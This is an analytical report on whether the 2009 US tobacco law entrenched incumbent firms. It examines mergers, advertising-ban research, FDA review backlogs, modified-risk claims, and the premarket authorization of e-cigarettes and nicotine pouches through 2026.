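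The Reynolds-Lorillard merger explains changes in concentration better than the Act does, unless the Act caused the merger. The Act might have contributed by making new cigarettes harder to launch, which would make an established brand such as Newport more valuable and buying a competitor a better way to grow. But companies in a shrinking market have a reason to merge even without regulation, since they can close factories and share sales staff. Consolidation was also well under way before the Act, with Altria's purchase of the U.S. Smokeless Tobacco Company and the merger that created Reynolds American.

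The long decline of smoking would have hurt Philip Morris under any law. Altria estimates that cigarette sales fell by about 6% in the year to June 2026. It attributes 2.5 points of that to people quitting or dying faster than others start smoking, 1.9 points to higher prices, and the remaining 1.6 points to household finances, movement to other nicotine products and other factors. The decline has slowed mainly because this last group of factors accounted for 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. Alpha Spread, an investment-research site, reported that cigarette volumes fell by 8.2% in the third quarter of 2025, whereas Altria's fell by 2.9% in the same quarter of 2026.

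These estimates come from Altria's model, which has no separate entry for regulation. The Act could have affected several of the components, for example by changing how many young people start smoking. Altria attributes the growth of discount brands mainly to pressure on household budgets, and its management said in October 2026 that the cost of living had risen by about 30% since 2021. Budget pressure fits the timing of the recent growth better than the 2009 law does, because the law changed little between 2025 and 2026.

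### Do advertising limits help market leaders?

Other countries offer a way to test R.J. Reynolds's complaint about advertising limits. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, followed 64 countries from 2001 to 2017 and recorded when each banned tobacco advertising in any of seven media, such as television and radio, billboards, magazines and shops.

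Mirza argues that advertising builds goodwill that fades over time. After a ban, companies can only rely on the goodwill they already have, and a large brand has more of it than a small one. So a ban should hurt smaller firms more and increase concentration.

The study used a difference-in-differences design. It compared the change in concentration in countries that introduced their first ban during the period with the change over the same years in countries that did not. The second group consisted of countries that already had a ban before 2001 and the few that never adopted one. The basic equation is:

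HHI in a country and year = a constant + δ × (1 if a ban is in force, otherwise 0) + a fixed effect for the country + a fixed effect for the year + an error term

The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as a history of state monopoly, and the year effects remove changes common to all countries. δ then measures the change associated with the ban. Mirza also ran versions that controlled for trade, foreign investment, income, smoking rates and cigarette prices.

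Concentration rose by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 600 points on the scale used above. That is about 14% of the sample average of 0.44. With all of the controls, the estimated increase was still 0.052. In developing countries it was about 0.08, and most of it appeared by the third year after a ban. There was little sign of a change in the three or four years before a ban, which is evidence that governments were not reacting to concentration that was already rising.

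In developed countries, however, the estimate was 0.01 without controls and 0.002 with them, and neither was statistically significant. Mirza suggests that these countries already had many restrictions and well-informed smokers by 2001. The United States was one of them, having banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in the early 1970s. In this design, a country with an earlier ban counts as having one throughout, so further restrictions such as those of 2009 would not count as a change.

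The main result is also uncertain because most countries in the comparison group already had bans. If those older bans were still changing the market, the estimate for the new ones would be inaccurate. The results by strength of ban are hard to interpret too. According to the abstract, limited bans had little or no effect, but one set of estimates puts their effect at 0.081, close to the 0.095 for comprehensive bans. Mirza acknowledges that the results depend on how one classifies the policies.

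The studies of the American broadcasting ban that Mirza reviews disagree. One found that concentration became more stable or rose after the ban, while another found that the ban reduced market power. The 2009 Act was also much narrower than a comprehensive ban, and federal courts later struck down its limit on colour advertising. The research gives some support to Reynolds's general argument, but little reason to expect a large effect in the United States.

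### What a better test would look like

An event study could get closer to the law's effect than a comparison of market shares years apart. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn in the future, so an unexpected step towards the law should move them immediately, before taxes, mergers and changes in smoking have time to interfere. The researcher first estimates how each company's shares normally move with the market, using perhaps a year of earlier trading. The abnormal return on the day of an event is then:

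abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × return on the whole market)

Here *a* and *b* come from the earlier period. If investors thought the law would help Philip Morris and hurt its rivals, Altria should have gained on good news for the bill while Reynolds American and Lorillard lost. If they thought it would protect all existing firms from newcomers, all three should have gained. If they saw it mainly as a burden, all three should have lost.

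Altria's total shareholder return in 2009 was 39.1%, higher than the S&P 500's, but this is no substitute for such a test. The company had also beaten the index in each of the previous nine years, and the tax increase, the purchase of the smokeless tobacco company and a recovery from the financial crisis all happened in 2009 too.

The law's effect on share prices is hard to measure, mainly because its passage surprised almost nobody after years of negotiations and votes in Congress. If the law was worth 5% of Altria's value and the Senate's vote in June 2009 raised its chance of passing from 80% to 100%, the shares should have risen by only 1%, about as much as they might move on an ordinary day. A convincing study would have to combine many events over several years, including setbacks such as the House negotiators' rejection of the bill in 2004, when share prices should have moved the other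 way. It would also have to exclude days with other important tobacco news, such as court rulings and tax votes.

Even a clear result would apply only to companies with traded shares. It could show that investors expected the law to shift profits from Reynolds to Philip Morris, but not what the law would cost a company that did not yet exist. A comparison with cigars could help with the latter, since the FDA did not extend its authority to them until 2016. In 2009 the share of machine-made large cigars sold under Altria's Black & Mild brand rose 1.3 points to 29.9%, although the Act's rules on new products did not cover cigars. The comparison is imperfect because smokers could switch to cigars to avoid higher cigarette taxes or the ban on flavoured cigarettes, so the Act itself may have changed the cigar market.

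## What happened to new and less harmful tobacco products?

Market shares cover only the products that reached the shops. The best record of those that did not is the FDA's count of applications and decisions, which for the early years mostly shows applications waiting for a decision.

### The queue

The FDA published its guidance on substantial equivalence on 5 January 2011, eleven weeks before the 22 March deadline for provisional reports. Filing one let a manufacturer keep selling a product it had launched since the cut-off date. *New Tobacco Products* (2013), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 3,165 provisional reports, all but 50 of which arrived in the last three weeks before the deadline. The FDA had estimated that each would take 360 hours to prepare, about nine weeks of one person's work, and some manufacturers told GAO it took longer.

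Products in reports filed later could not go on sale until the FDA made a decision. By 7 January 2013 the FDA had received 623 such reports and had not finished the scientific review of any. Even the preliminary checks, which established only whether the FDA regulated the product and whether the report was complete, took a median of a year and nine months for provisional reports and about six months for the later ones.

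The FDA and the manufacturers blamed each other for the slow reviews. FDA officials said that most reports lacked basic information, such as a full description of the new product or of the older one the manufacturer said it resembled, and the agency had sent letters about missing material for 2,559 of them. Manufacturers said that the FDA kept asking for more. In September 2011, six months after the deadline, it told them to include an environmental assessment. The FDA also had too few trained reviewers and a slow computer system, even though it had not spent $603 million of the nearly $1.1 billion in industry fees it had collected by the end of September 2012.

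The first decisions came on 25 June 2013, four years after the Act and about 20 months after the companies had filed. The FDA allowed two cigarettes and refused four others, partly for lack of evidence that the comparison products were valid. Both approvals went to Lorillard, which had warned in 2008 that the bill would favour its larger rivals. Its chief executive, Murray Kessler, told investors that the two cigarettes, non-menthol versions of Newport, had been "ready to go ... for years", according to CSP Daily News' *Lorillard's Non-Menthol Gold Mine*. Companies had already withdrawn reports for 136 products, according to *FDA announces decisions on substantial equivalence applications* (2013), a notice from NAQC, an association of stop-smoking helplines.

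By the end of 2013 the FDA had decided 30 of 4,490 reports, according to the GAO. FDA Law Blog's *When is a very very long delay the same thing* (2013) argued that a delay this long amounts to a ban. That was true for a company with a finished cigarette it could not sell, but a company with a provisional report could keep selling its product during the delay.

The queue did get shorter. The FDA set time targets for its decisions, as the auditors had recommended, and from March 2014 it began reviewing new reports as they arrived. By September 2020 the FDA had allowed 1,419 products and refused 409, while companies had withdrawn 2,184 reports, according to its *Actions on Tobacco Product Marketing Applications From CY 2013 to FY 2020*. The FDA (2018) thought many companies withdrew because they expected a refusal. In 2021 it issued a rule on what a report must contain, ten years after the deadline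 for the first 3,000 reports.

Established companies lost some products too. In September 2015 the FDA ordered R.J. Reynolds to stop selling four cigarettes that it had launched before the 2011 deadline, including Camel Crush Bold, which had a menthol capsule in the filter. But by March 2018 the FDA had refused only 84 of nearly 3,600 provisional reports, a total that had grown partly because it had split up some reports that covered several products. The next month it stopped reviewing about 1,500 of the rest, which it considered least likely to raise new health questions. Many were for cigarettes whose only change was a switch to paper that met fire-safety standards. The products it stopped reviewing can normally stay on sale for good, though no company may use them as comparison products in a later report. The cut-off date therefore had little effect on much of what the industry launched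 between 2007 and 2011.

### How far launches fell

Companies didn't need the FDA's permission to launch tobacco products before 2009, so the agency has no count of earlier launches. The provisional reports give a rough estimate of nearly 900 products launched or altered each year over about four years. In the next seven years, the FDA allowed 601 products that were not yet on sale, or about 86 a year. That is a fall of roughly 90%, but the true fall was probably smaller, because state fire-safety laws forced many of the earlier changes and companies had a strong incentive to launch whatever they had ready before March 2011.

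Figures for cigarettes alone start in October 2019. This table combines the FDA's *SE Acceptance Phase Metrics* with its *EX REQ Metrics for Acceptance and Review/Action Phases*, which cover exemptions for minor changes to additives. The FDA says its exemption data are generally accurate to within 10%.

| Year to September | Equivalence reports allowed | Equivalence reports refused | Exemptions allowed | Exemptions refused |
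|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 105 | 9 | 183 | 62 |
| 2021 | 15 | 0 | 117 | 10 |
| 2022 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2023 | 16 | 14 | 641 | 56 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 53 | 33 |
| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 652 |
| Total | 151 | 24 | 1,079 | 813 |

Companies have almost stopped filing equivalence reports for cigarettes. The FDA received 335 in the year to September 2022 and 10 in the year to September 2025.

The exemption is now the main way to change a cigarette. Few companies used it at first, because the FDA had not defined a "minor modification". The agency had received 23 requests by January 2013 and later found 20 of them ineligible. Companies can use the exemption only to modify products they already sell, so newcomers cannot use it. It favours incumbents more plainly than any other procedure in the Act. But incumbents' results have been erratic. The FDA refused 652 cigarette requests in the year to September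 2025, then allowed 78 and refused 9 in the next six months.

### Why a frozen range suits the leader

A company that wants to take customers from a dominant brand can charge less, advertise more or sell something the brand lacks. The 1998 settlement and the Act restricted advertising, and the FDA's reviews restricted new products. That left price, and the small discount makers won customers by charging less.

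The leader also has less to gain from a new product than its rivals, because more of the buyers would already be its customers. Suppose a new cigarette wins 1% of the market and draws smokers from every brand in proportion to its size. If the new cigarette is a Marlboro, about 40% of its buyers were already smoking Marlboro, so the brand gains about 0.6 points. A brand with 5% of the market would gain 0.95 points from the same launch. The smaller brand therefore loses more from a rule that stops both launches, and Marlboro keeps the customers it would have lost to the smaller brand's new cigarette.

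The same rules also held back Philip Morris. It needed the FDA's permission to reformulate Marlboro or launch a new discount brand. As cigarette sales fell, it needed other products, which had to go through full premarket review. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, which took opposite sides on the Act, are now trying to overturn the FDA's premarket rule in court. They complain that it delays their vapes and nicotine pouches by years while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

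### Three products that sought a health claim

Modified risk orders, which let a company advertise lower harm or exposure, have been much rarer than orders to sell. The first went to General Snus, a Swedish brand of moist tobacco that users place under the lip. Its maker, Swedish Match, applied in June 2014. In November 2015 the FDA allowed the company to sell eight versions, issuing the first premarket orders under the Act, but it did not allow the health claim until 22 October 2019. The packs can now carry a statement that using General Snus instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six conditions, including lung cancer and heart disease. The FDA (2024) renewed the orders five years later.

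The company had decades of Swedish health data on snus users. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Highlights and Insights from the General Snus Modified Risk Tobacco Product Decision* (2020) concluded that the process works for an applicant with "extensive evidence on an established product" and the patience to see it through. A new product has no such history. The claim did little for sales, and snus remains a minor product in the United States.

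The Swedish data eventually helped a newer product. On 30 June 2026 the FDA (2026) allowed nearly the same claim for 20 versions of ZYN, a nicotine pouch from the same company. HCPLive (2026) reported that the case relied largely on the pouches' similarity to snus, because no long-term data on pouches existed.

IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, had a harder time. Its maker, Philip Morris International, had been part of Altria until 2008, and Altria held the American rights. Philip Morris International applied for a health claim in December 2016 and for permission to sell in March 2017. The FDA allowed sales in April 2019, after 25 months, although the law gives it 180 days. In July 2020 it let the company say that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but for lack of evidence it rejected the stronger claim that switching reduces disease.

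R.J. Reynolds, a competitor, then used its patents to force IQOS off the American market. It complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In September 2021 the commission ruled that IQOS infringed two of Reynolds's patents, and its import ban took effect at the end of November. Altria had been selling the device for two years and only in parts of the South-East, so sales were still small. Philip Morris International later agreed to pay Altria about $2.7 billion for the American rights, settled with Reynolds's parent company in early 2024 and relaunched IQOS in Austin, Texas, in March 2025. The patent dispute kept IQOS off the market for more than three years, longer than the two-year delay caused by the FDA's review.

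It is hard to know how many smokers would have switched. Heated tobacco has taken more than a third of the tobacco market in Japan, but IQOS had less competition there because Japan does not allow shops to sell e-cigarettes with nicotine. Americans can also buy only an old version of IQOS. The FDA renewed the exposure claim on 17 April 2026, according to its list of *Modified Risk Granted Orders*, but Tobacco Reporter noted that IQOS's maker was still waiting for a decision on its newer devices.

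The third product was a cigarette from 22nd Century, a small company in New York State that grew tobacco with about 95% less nicotine than usual. The FDA allowed the company to sell the cigarettes in December 2019 and to make claims for them, under the name VLN, on 23 December 2021. The claims concern nicotine and the prospect of smoking less, because VLN smoke is about as toxic as other cigarette smoke. Much of the supporting research came from publicly funded trials that used cigarettes supplied by the company.

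VLN is the best evidence that a small company could get through both reviews. It sold very little after its launch around Chicago in 2022, but that was because most smokers want nicotine and can buy Marlboro in the same shop, not because of the FDA. The orders expire in December 2026, and in May the FDA asked for public comment on renewing them, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eyes Renewal for 'Safer' Cigarettes* (2026).

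The law firm Keller and Heckman, in *FDA Authorizes Modified Risk Claims*, describes the whole programme as slow and its output as limited. The one other product it lists is Copenhagen Classic Snuff, an old Altria brand. Philip Morris International, a former Altria subsidiary, bought Swedish Match in 2022, so the two companies now own every product on that list except VLN. Swedish Match was independent when it won its snus orders, so Philip Morris International paid for that advantage, although the resulting ownership looks like entrenchment.

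### Menthol and nicotine in existing cigarettes

For cigarettes already on sale, the burden of proof fell on the FDA. Its scientific advisers reported in March 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The FDA did not propose a ban until April 2022. It sent a final version to the White House in October 2023, and the Biden administration postponed it in April 2024, an election year. The Trump administration withdrew it on 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration.

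Menthol cigarettes make up more than a third of the market, and the delay most benefited the owners of Newport, first Lorillard and then Reynolds. Philip Morris sold menthol Marlboros but depended on them far less.

A cap on nicotine would affect every company. The FDA first announced plans for one in March 2018 under Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, dropped them when he left in 2019, and revived them in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*. The agency published the proposal on 16 January 2025, four days before the Biden administration ended. The limit would be 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, according to PolicyRisk's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025). Ordinary cigarettes contain about 17, so the cap would cut nicotine by roughly 96%.

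According to Roll Call's *FDA moves to limit nicotine in cigarettes, some other tobacco* (2025), the cap would also cover rolling tobacco, cigars and pipe tobacco, and companies would have two years after a final rule to comply, with no gradual reduction. The cap would give 22nd Century the market that VLN could not win, because its competitors would also have to sell very-low-nicotine cigarettes.

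The tobacco industry opposes the cap. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* quotes Mitch Zeller, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre, as saying that an administration that adopted the cap would be "completely on the correct side of the law". In the same article, Jamie Tam, a tobacco researcher at Rutgers, suggested that the current administration might have given it a lower priority. The proposal was still on the FDA's list of tobacco rules in July 2026, a year and a half after publication.

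### Caution about which products?

The FDA (2026) said it would consider changes to its premarket rule. Two days later, in Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), Jacob Sullum criticized the agency's huge backlog and routine violations of the statutory deadline, and argued that reform could help smokers move to less harmful products. The anti-smoking foundation Truth Initiative responded to the announcement by asking the agency to keep strict scientific review, in *FDA Must Maintain Strong Scientific Review Process for New Tobacco Products* (2026).

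The FDA's case for caution is strongest on health claims. For decades, companies sold "light" cigarettes as safer, but smokers inhaled more deeply and the risk did not fall. The FDA has said the law set the bar for such claims "very high for good reason". Five years is still a long time to assess snus, which had a better record than almost any other tobacco product, but caution about health claims is sound in principle.

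Caution about new cigarettes also probably did little harm to smokers' health. A new cigarette only has to be no worse than an old one, so the queue mostly kept out products about as deadly as those already on sale. Smokers lost some choice, and the market lost some competition, which matters for entrenchment.

The critics have a stronger case on IQOS. The FDA took two years to decide whether to allow its sale, while Marlboro cigarettes remained widely available. The risk that a new product would attract teenagers is a good reason to review it before sale, but existing cigarettes would not have passed such a review.

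More than seventeen years after the Act, the FDA has not brought into force any standard of its own for what cigarettes may contain. The agency bore the burden of proof, and three administrations in turn dropped, postponed or withdrew its main proposals. A lack of scientific evidence does not explain the delay, since the FDA's advisers had made their case on menthol by 2011. Companies with cigarettes on sale in February 2007 gained from slow reviews, which held back new competitors, and from slow rule-making, which kept new standards off their own products. Lorillard and Reynolds gained along with Philip Morris, and on menthol they probably gained more.

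## Who could enter the market for e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches?

E-cigarettes offer a cleaner test of whether the Act kept newcomers out, because that market developed without federal regulation until the FDA imposed its rules. An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. A nicotine pouch is a small bag of nicotine and flavouring, with no tobacco leaf, that the user tucks under the lip. Few Americans used either in 2009.

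The e-cigarette market was easy to enter at first. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* (Levy, Thirlway and colleagues, 2023) describes how start-ups had Chinese factories make the devices and sold them online or through specialist vape shops, where they did not have to pay for shelf space. Five sellers led the market in conventional shops at different times from 2011 to 2018: NJOY, CB Distributors, Blu, Vuse and Juul. NJOY had 30% of sales in those shops in 2011 but filed for bankruptcy in 2016.

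Cigarette companies began entering the market in 2012. Lorillard bought Blu, Japan Tobacco International bought Logic, Altria launched MarkTen, and Reynolds launched Vuse in late 2013 with heavy advertising and discounts. By the end of 2014, Vuse led in conventional shops. But those shops accounted for less than 30% of all e-cigarette sales, and Levy and colleagues think the cigarette companies' share of the whole market probably never reached a quarter.

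### The 2016 rule

The Act at first covered cigarettes, rolling tobacco and smokeless tobacco, but it let the FDA add other tobacco products by regulation. In May 2016 the FDA issued the Deeming Rule, which deemed these products, including e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, subject to the Act from 8 August. In 2022 Congress added products made with synthetic nicotine.

The cut-off date stayed at 15 February 2007. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on the American market that day, so makers had no old product to which a new one could be substantially equivalent. The FDA received 24,766 premarket applications for e-cigarettes and no equivalence reports in the year to September 2025, according to its annual report to Congress, *Tobacco Regulation Activities*.

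Technically, every e-cigarette on sale became illegal when the rule took effect. The FDA promised not to enforce it for two years while companies applied, and for another year while it reviewed the applications. In 2017 it moved the application deadline for e-cigarettes to August 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as its reviews took. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by Altria's pouch and e-cigarette subsidiaries, recounts that the American Academy of Pediatrics sued and that a federal court in Maryland threw out the extension in 2019. The court eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020 and let products stay on the market for another year if their makers met it.

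That grace period covered only products on sale on 8 August 2016, so that date in effect became a second cut-off. Juul had launched in June 2015, so it could keep selling while the FDA considered its application. A company that started in 2017 needed an FDA order before it could legally sell its product.

Altria lobbied for the Act in 2009, when it led the cigarette market, but later wanted weaker rules for e-cigarettes, a market where it was behind. In 2016 it gave members of Congress draft language to weaken the FDA's authority over e-cigarettes, and a bill by Representative Tom Cole copied that language word for word, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Hidden Agenda* (2024).

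### What an application took

An e-cigarette had to pass the same public-health test as a new cigarette. In October 2021 the FDA issued a rule on what an application must contain. One manufacturer had counted nearly 100 pieces of required information in the draft, more than for a prescription drug. The draft also included 30 tables of design details and called for extensive data on how the product would affect the behaviour of users and non-users, which usually means trials or large surveys.

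The FDA handles an application in three stages. It first decides whether to accept the application, mostly by checking its forms and format. It then decides whether to file it, based on whether it contains enough information for a scientific review. The full review comes last. The law's 180-day limit runs from receipt, but the FDA starts counting when it has the last item it needs. That item can be product samples, which the FDA will not take until it has accepted the application.

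Helix, which makes Altria's on! pouches, applied for some flavoured versions in September 2024, and the FDA accepted the applications 321 days later. It rejected another set after 179 days because Helix had used an old version of a form. Some applications from Altria's subsidiaries have waited more than six years. These examples come from a litigant, which has reason to pick the worst cases, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has also criticised the delays. Its *Tobacco Products*, published in September 2026, urged the FDA to monitor how long its reviews take. Burr (2026), in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, cites GAO's figure of 507 days for the average review between 2018 and 2025, nearly three times the legal limit.

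In 2016 the FDA estimated that an application would cost on average a little over $100,000 for a nicotine liquid and just under $500,000 for a device, while manufacturers put the cost in the millions. Even at the FDA's estimate, the cost was ruinous for a vape shop that mixed its own liquids, because each flavour and strength counts as a separate product. A shop with 200 products would have needed more than $20 million. Reynolds also complained about the cost per product, but a company that sells a few products in huge numbers can spread that cost over many more sales.

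User fees, by contrast, favour e-cigarette makers, which pay none, although the FDA says e-cigarettes take up a sizable part of its tobacco centre's work. Companies selling cigarettes, cigars and other older products pay for all of the centre's work, so Philip Morris and Reynolds help fund the review of their competitors' applications.

### Twenty-six million applications

The FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* counts each e-cigarette product separately. The table shows the status, as of 30 September 2025, of the 26.6 million products for which companies had applied since October 2019. The number still pending comes from the report to Congress.

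| Outcome | E-cigarette products | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at the acceptance stage | 19.75 million | 74.1% |
| Refused at the filing stage | 5.17 million | 19.4% |
| Denied after review | 1.49 million | 5.6% |
| Withdrawn or closed | 83,000 | 0.3% |
| Still pending | 146,000 | 0.5% |
| Authorized | 39 | 0.00015% |

These figures make the odds look worse than they were for a serious applicant. One company applied for more than 17 million products in a single submission, which the FDA refused at the first stage. But the FDA denied about 1.5 million products that had passed both preliminary checks, or about 38,000 for each one it authorized. By December 2021 it had turned down more than a million products from smaller companies and authorized one brand, Reynolds's Vuse Solo.

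The FDA's backlog of applications for all tobacco products had fallen to about 149,000 by September 2025, according to the agency, and Burr puts it at almost 132,000 at the end of that year. Both figures are below the millions that Altria's subsidiaries refer to in their lawsuit.

The FDA has authorized at least nine more e-cigarettes since. HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026) put the total at 45 in May, after the FDA authorized products from Glas, a newcomer. CStore Decisions' *FDA Authorizes Three New Vape Products* reported three more from Juul in August, which makes 48. According to Vaping360's *About FDA's New Authorized E-Cigarette List*, the FDA's count treats near-identical versions of the same device as separate products and includes a Logic product that heats tobacco.

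Reynolds holds 16 of the 48 e-cigarette products on the FDA's (2026) list of authorized products, all of them Vuse devices or tobacco-flavoured refills. Altria's NJOY and Japan Tobacco's Logic hold another 18 between them, so cigarette companies own 34. Juul has eight and Glas has six. None of the 48 is a bottled liquid of the kind that small vape shops mixed. NJOY was still independent when the FDA authorized its first products in 2022, so the barrier was not absolute, but Altria bought it a year later.

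### What an authorization is worth

Altria had already tried to buy its way into the market once. Juul's share of e-cigarette sales in conventional shops rose from 9% in June 2017 to 77% in December 2018, when Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the company. Tobacco Tactics' *Altria*, a profile by a group that monitors the industry, records that Altria stopped selling its own e-cigarettes that month and agreed not to compete with Juul for six years. In April 2020 the FTC alleged that the deal broke antitrust law. By then Juul's estimated value had fallen from $38 billion to $12 billion, amid accusations that it had marketed aggressively to teenagers.

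In June 2022 the FDA refused Juul's applications and ordered all its products off the market. A court suspended the order a day later, the FDA put it on hold in July, and Juul never had to stop selling. Altria gave up its stake in Juul in March 2023 in exchange for some heated-tobacco patent rights, having lost almost all of the $12.8 billion it had invested. In July 2025 the FDA authorized five Juul products, though Juul was by then much smaller.

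Altria agreed to buy NJOY for $2.75 billion in the same month that it left Juul. That price also covered a brand, patents and staff, so it is a poor guide to the value of FDA permission alone. A better guide is a payment that depended on that permission. According to Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes*, Altria promised the sellers another $250 million if the FDA authorized one particular menthol pod, which it did in June 2024.

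Altria would not have promised $250 million for the permission unless it expected it to be worth at least that much. That is at least 500 times the FDA's 2016 estimate of the average cost of a device application. Part of the value is the ordinary profit on a popular flavour. But the FDA had never authorized a menthol e-cigarette before, and an order to sell a product is worth more when the product has fewer lawful competitors.

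An FDA marketing order does not protect a company from competitors' patents. In January 2025 the International Trade Commission found that NJOY's main product infringed Juul's patents and barred it from the American market starting at the end of March. Reynolds had used the same procedure against IQOS.

### Pouches

The FDA authorized its first nicotine pouches, 20 versions of Philip Morris International's ZYN, in January 2025. In September 2025 it began a pilot programme to speed up decisions on pouches. According to the Reason Foundation's *The FDA’s plan to fast-track nicotine pouches is long overdue*, the programme appeared open to the products of only four companies. If that is right, it favoured established firms more directly than anything in the Act, which required the same application from every company.

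The programme led to FDA orders for six on! PLUS pouches from Altria in December 2025. It then slowed over doubts about the data and the risk to young people, according to *United States* (2026), an April report by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking that cites Reuters. Until then, only Altria and its former subsidiary had pouches with FDA orders.

In May 2026 the FDA published new enforcement priorities for products on sale without its permission, saying it wanted products "supported by appropriate evidence" to replace the rest. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that the guidelines could let more unauthorized e-cigarettes and pouches onto the market, and that they surprised senior officials in the FDA's tobacco centre. *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids* (Lim, 2026) reported that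 by October a Reynolds subsidiary was promoting fruit-flavoured pods with colourful, scented mailings. On the FDA's May list, every refill for Vuse, Reynolds's e-cigarette brand, had been tobacco-flavoured.

### Flavours and the Supreme Court

Most of the 1.5 million denials concerned flavoured products. The FDA argued that sweet flavours attract children, so a company had to show that its flavoured e-cigarette was better than a tobacco-flavoured one at helping adult smokers quit or cut down. Few small companies had run a study comparing the two. Many said that the FDA's earlier guidance had led them to think they wouldn't need one, and that the agency had changed the test after they applied.

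The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi agreed with them in January 2024. On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, finding that the refusals were sufficiently consistent with the FDA's guidance. It sent back to the appeals court the question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had affected the outcome.

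The second ruling, *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.*, went against the FDA on 20 June 2025 by seven votes to two. The Court held that both the manufacturer of a refused product and the shops that would have sold it can challenge the refusal. A manufacturer can therefore sue jointly with a shop in the shop's home region, where the judges may be more sympathetic. Reynolds, which is based in North Carolina, had done this in the appeals court that covers Texas. Altria's 2026 lawsuit, also filed in Texas, has two Texas shops among its plaintiffs, and the FDA mentioned the suit when it announced that it would reconsider its premarket rule.

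Small manufacturers won another case on 19 August 2026. Law.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) reports that the same appeals court held that the FDA should have given public notice and taken comments before adopting its comparison test. Anderson's *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026) reports that the decision overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The companies still need the FDA's permission, and the agency must now decide their applications again.

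By then the FDA had relaxed the test. Glas's mango and blueberry pods were the first fruit flavours it authorized, and in a three-month study they did not help smokers significantly more than a tobacco-flavoured product. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, quotes an FDA memo saying that Glas "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit". The FDA reasoned that young people were unlikely to use a device that its owner has to unlock. Juul's newest device also has an age-verification system, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026). Newcomers that can build an age lock may find it a cheaper way into the market than running a large trial.

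### The companies that did not wait

In January 2020 the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured cartridges but left out disposable e-cigarettes, which come filled and are thrown away when empty. Manufacturers, mostly Chinese, then supplied flavoured disposables, and few sought FDA permission. By November 2026 Chinese-owned disposable brands dominated the American market, according to *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

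The market share of unauthorized e-cigarettes is uncertain. Burr writes that an estimated 86% of e-cigarettes in the United States are illicit, but he does not name the source of the estimate, and he chairs a coalition that wants the FDA to authorize more products. GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (March 2026) put the number of types on sale at more than 6,000, of which the FDA had authorized 39. A few authorized products might sell far more than thousands of obscure ones, so this count does not establish their share of sales. Sales data would settle the question, but the usual store surveys cover vape shops and websites poorly. The evidence still suggests that unauthorized products have well over half of the market.

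These manufacturers had much less to lose than Altria or Reynolds, which have shareholders and factories within reach of American courts. Only owners of domestic factories had to register with the FDA, which proposed in June 2026 to extend the requirement to foreign ones. The FDA also took action against few shops. In the year to September 2025 it inspected about 119,000 tobacco retailers, but it sent only about 120 warning letters to physical shops for selling unauthorized products and sought fines of a little over $21,000 each from 20 of them.

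The government has since put more effort into stopping illegal imports. Two border operations in the same year seized 6.5 million e-cigarettes worth well over $100 million, almost all from China. The FDA refused entry to more than 9,000 tobacco products, up from 100 two years earlier. Customs officers seized more than 18 million units in a later operation, according to Burr. In October 2026 authorities found a factory making illegal vapes in the United States, a sign that Chinese manufacturers had moved some production there to avoid border enforcement.

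Small American companies that obeyed the law were in the worst position. They paid for applications, or stopped selling when the FDA rejected their products, and lost customers to sellers that did neither. The shops in Altria's lawsuit say the same has happened to them. Cigarette companies have responded partly by lobbying states for registries of e-cigarettes that shops may sell. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the companies want to eliminate competitors, and the bills would also let products stay on sale while an application or a court case is pending. Such a law would protect Altria's and Reynolds's products, both authorized and unauthorized, and shut out manufacturers that had never applied.

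### Who moved smokers away from cigarettes?

Levy and colleagues argue that independent companies did most of the work of developing the e-cigarette market, and that cigarette companies followed when they had to. They explain this by what each kind of firm has to lose. Altria made $3.80 on a pack of cigarettes in early 2026. Suppose any seller would make $1 (an invented figure) if the smoker vaped instead. An independent gains $1 when he switches. If he smokes Marlboro and switches to an Altria e-cigarette, Altria loses $2.80. But if he would otherwise switch to Juul, Altria makes either $1 or nothing, so it has good reason to sell e-cigarettes too.

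Altria, Reynolds and Lorillard moved into e-cigarettes after start-ups had built the market. Juul then overtook the cigarette companies' brands, whose combined share of e-cigarette sales in conventional shops fell from 78% in September 2017 to 25% by July 2018. Altria later paid $12.8 billion for part of Juul.

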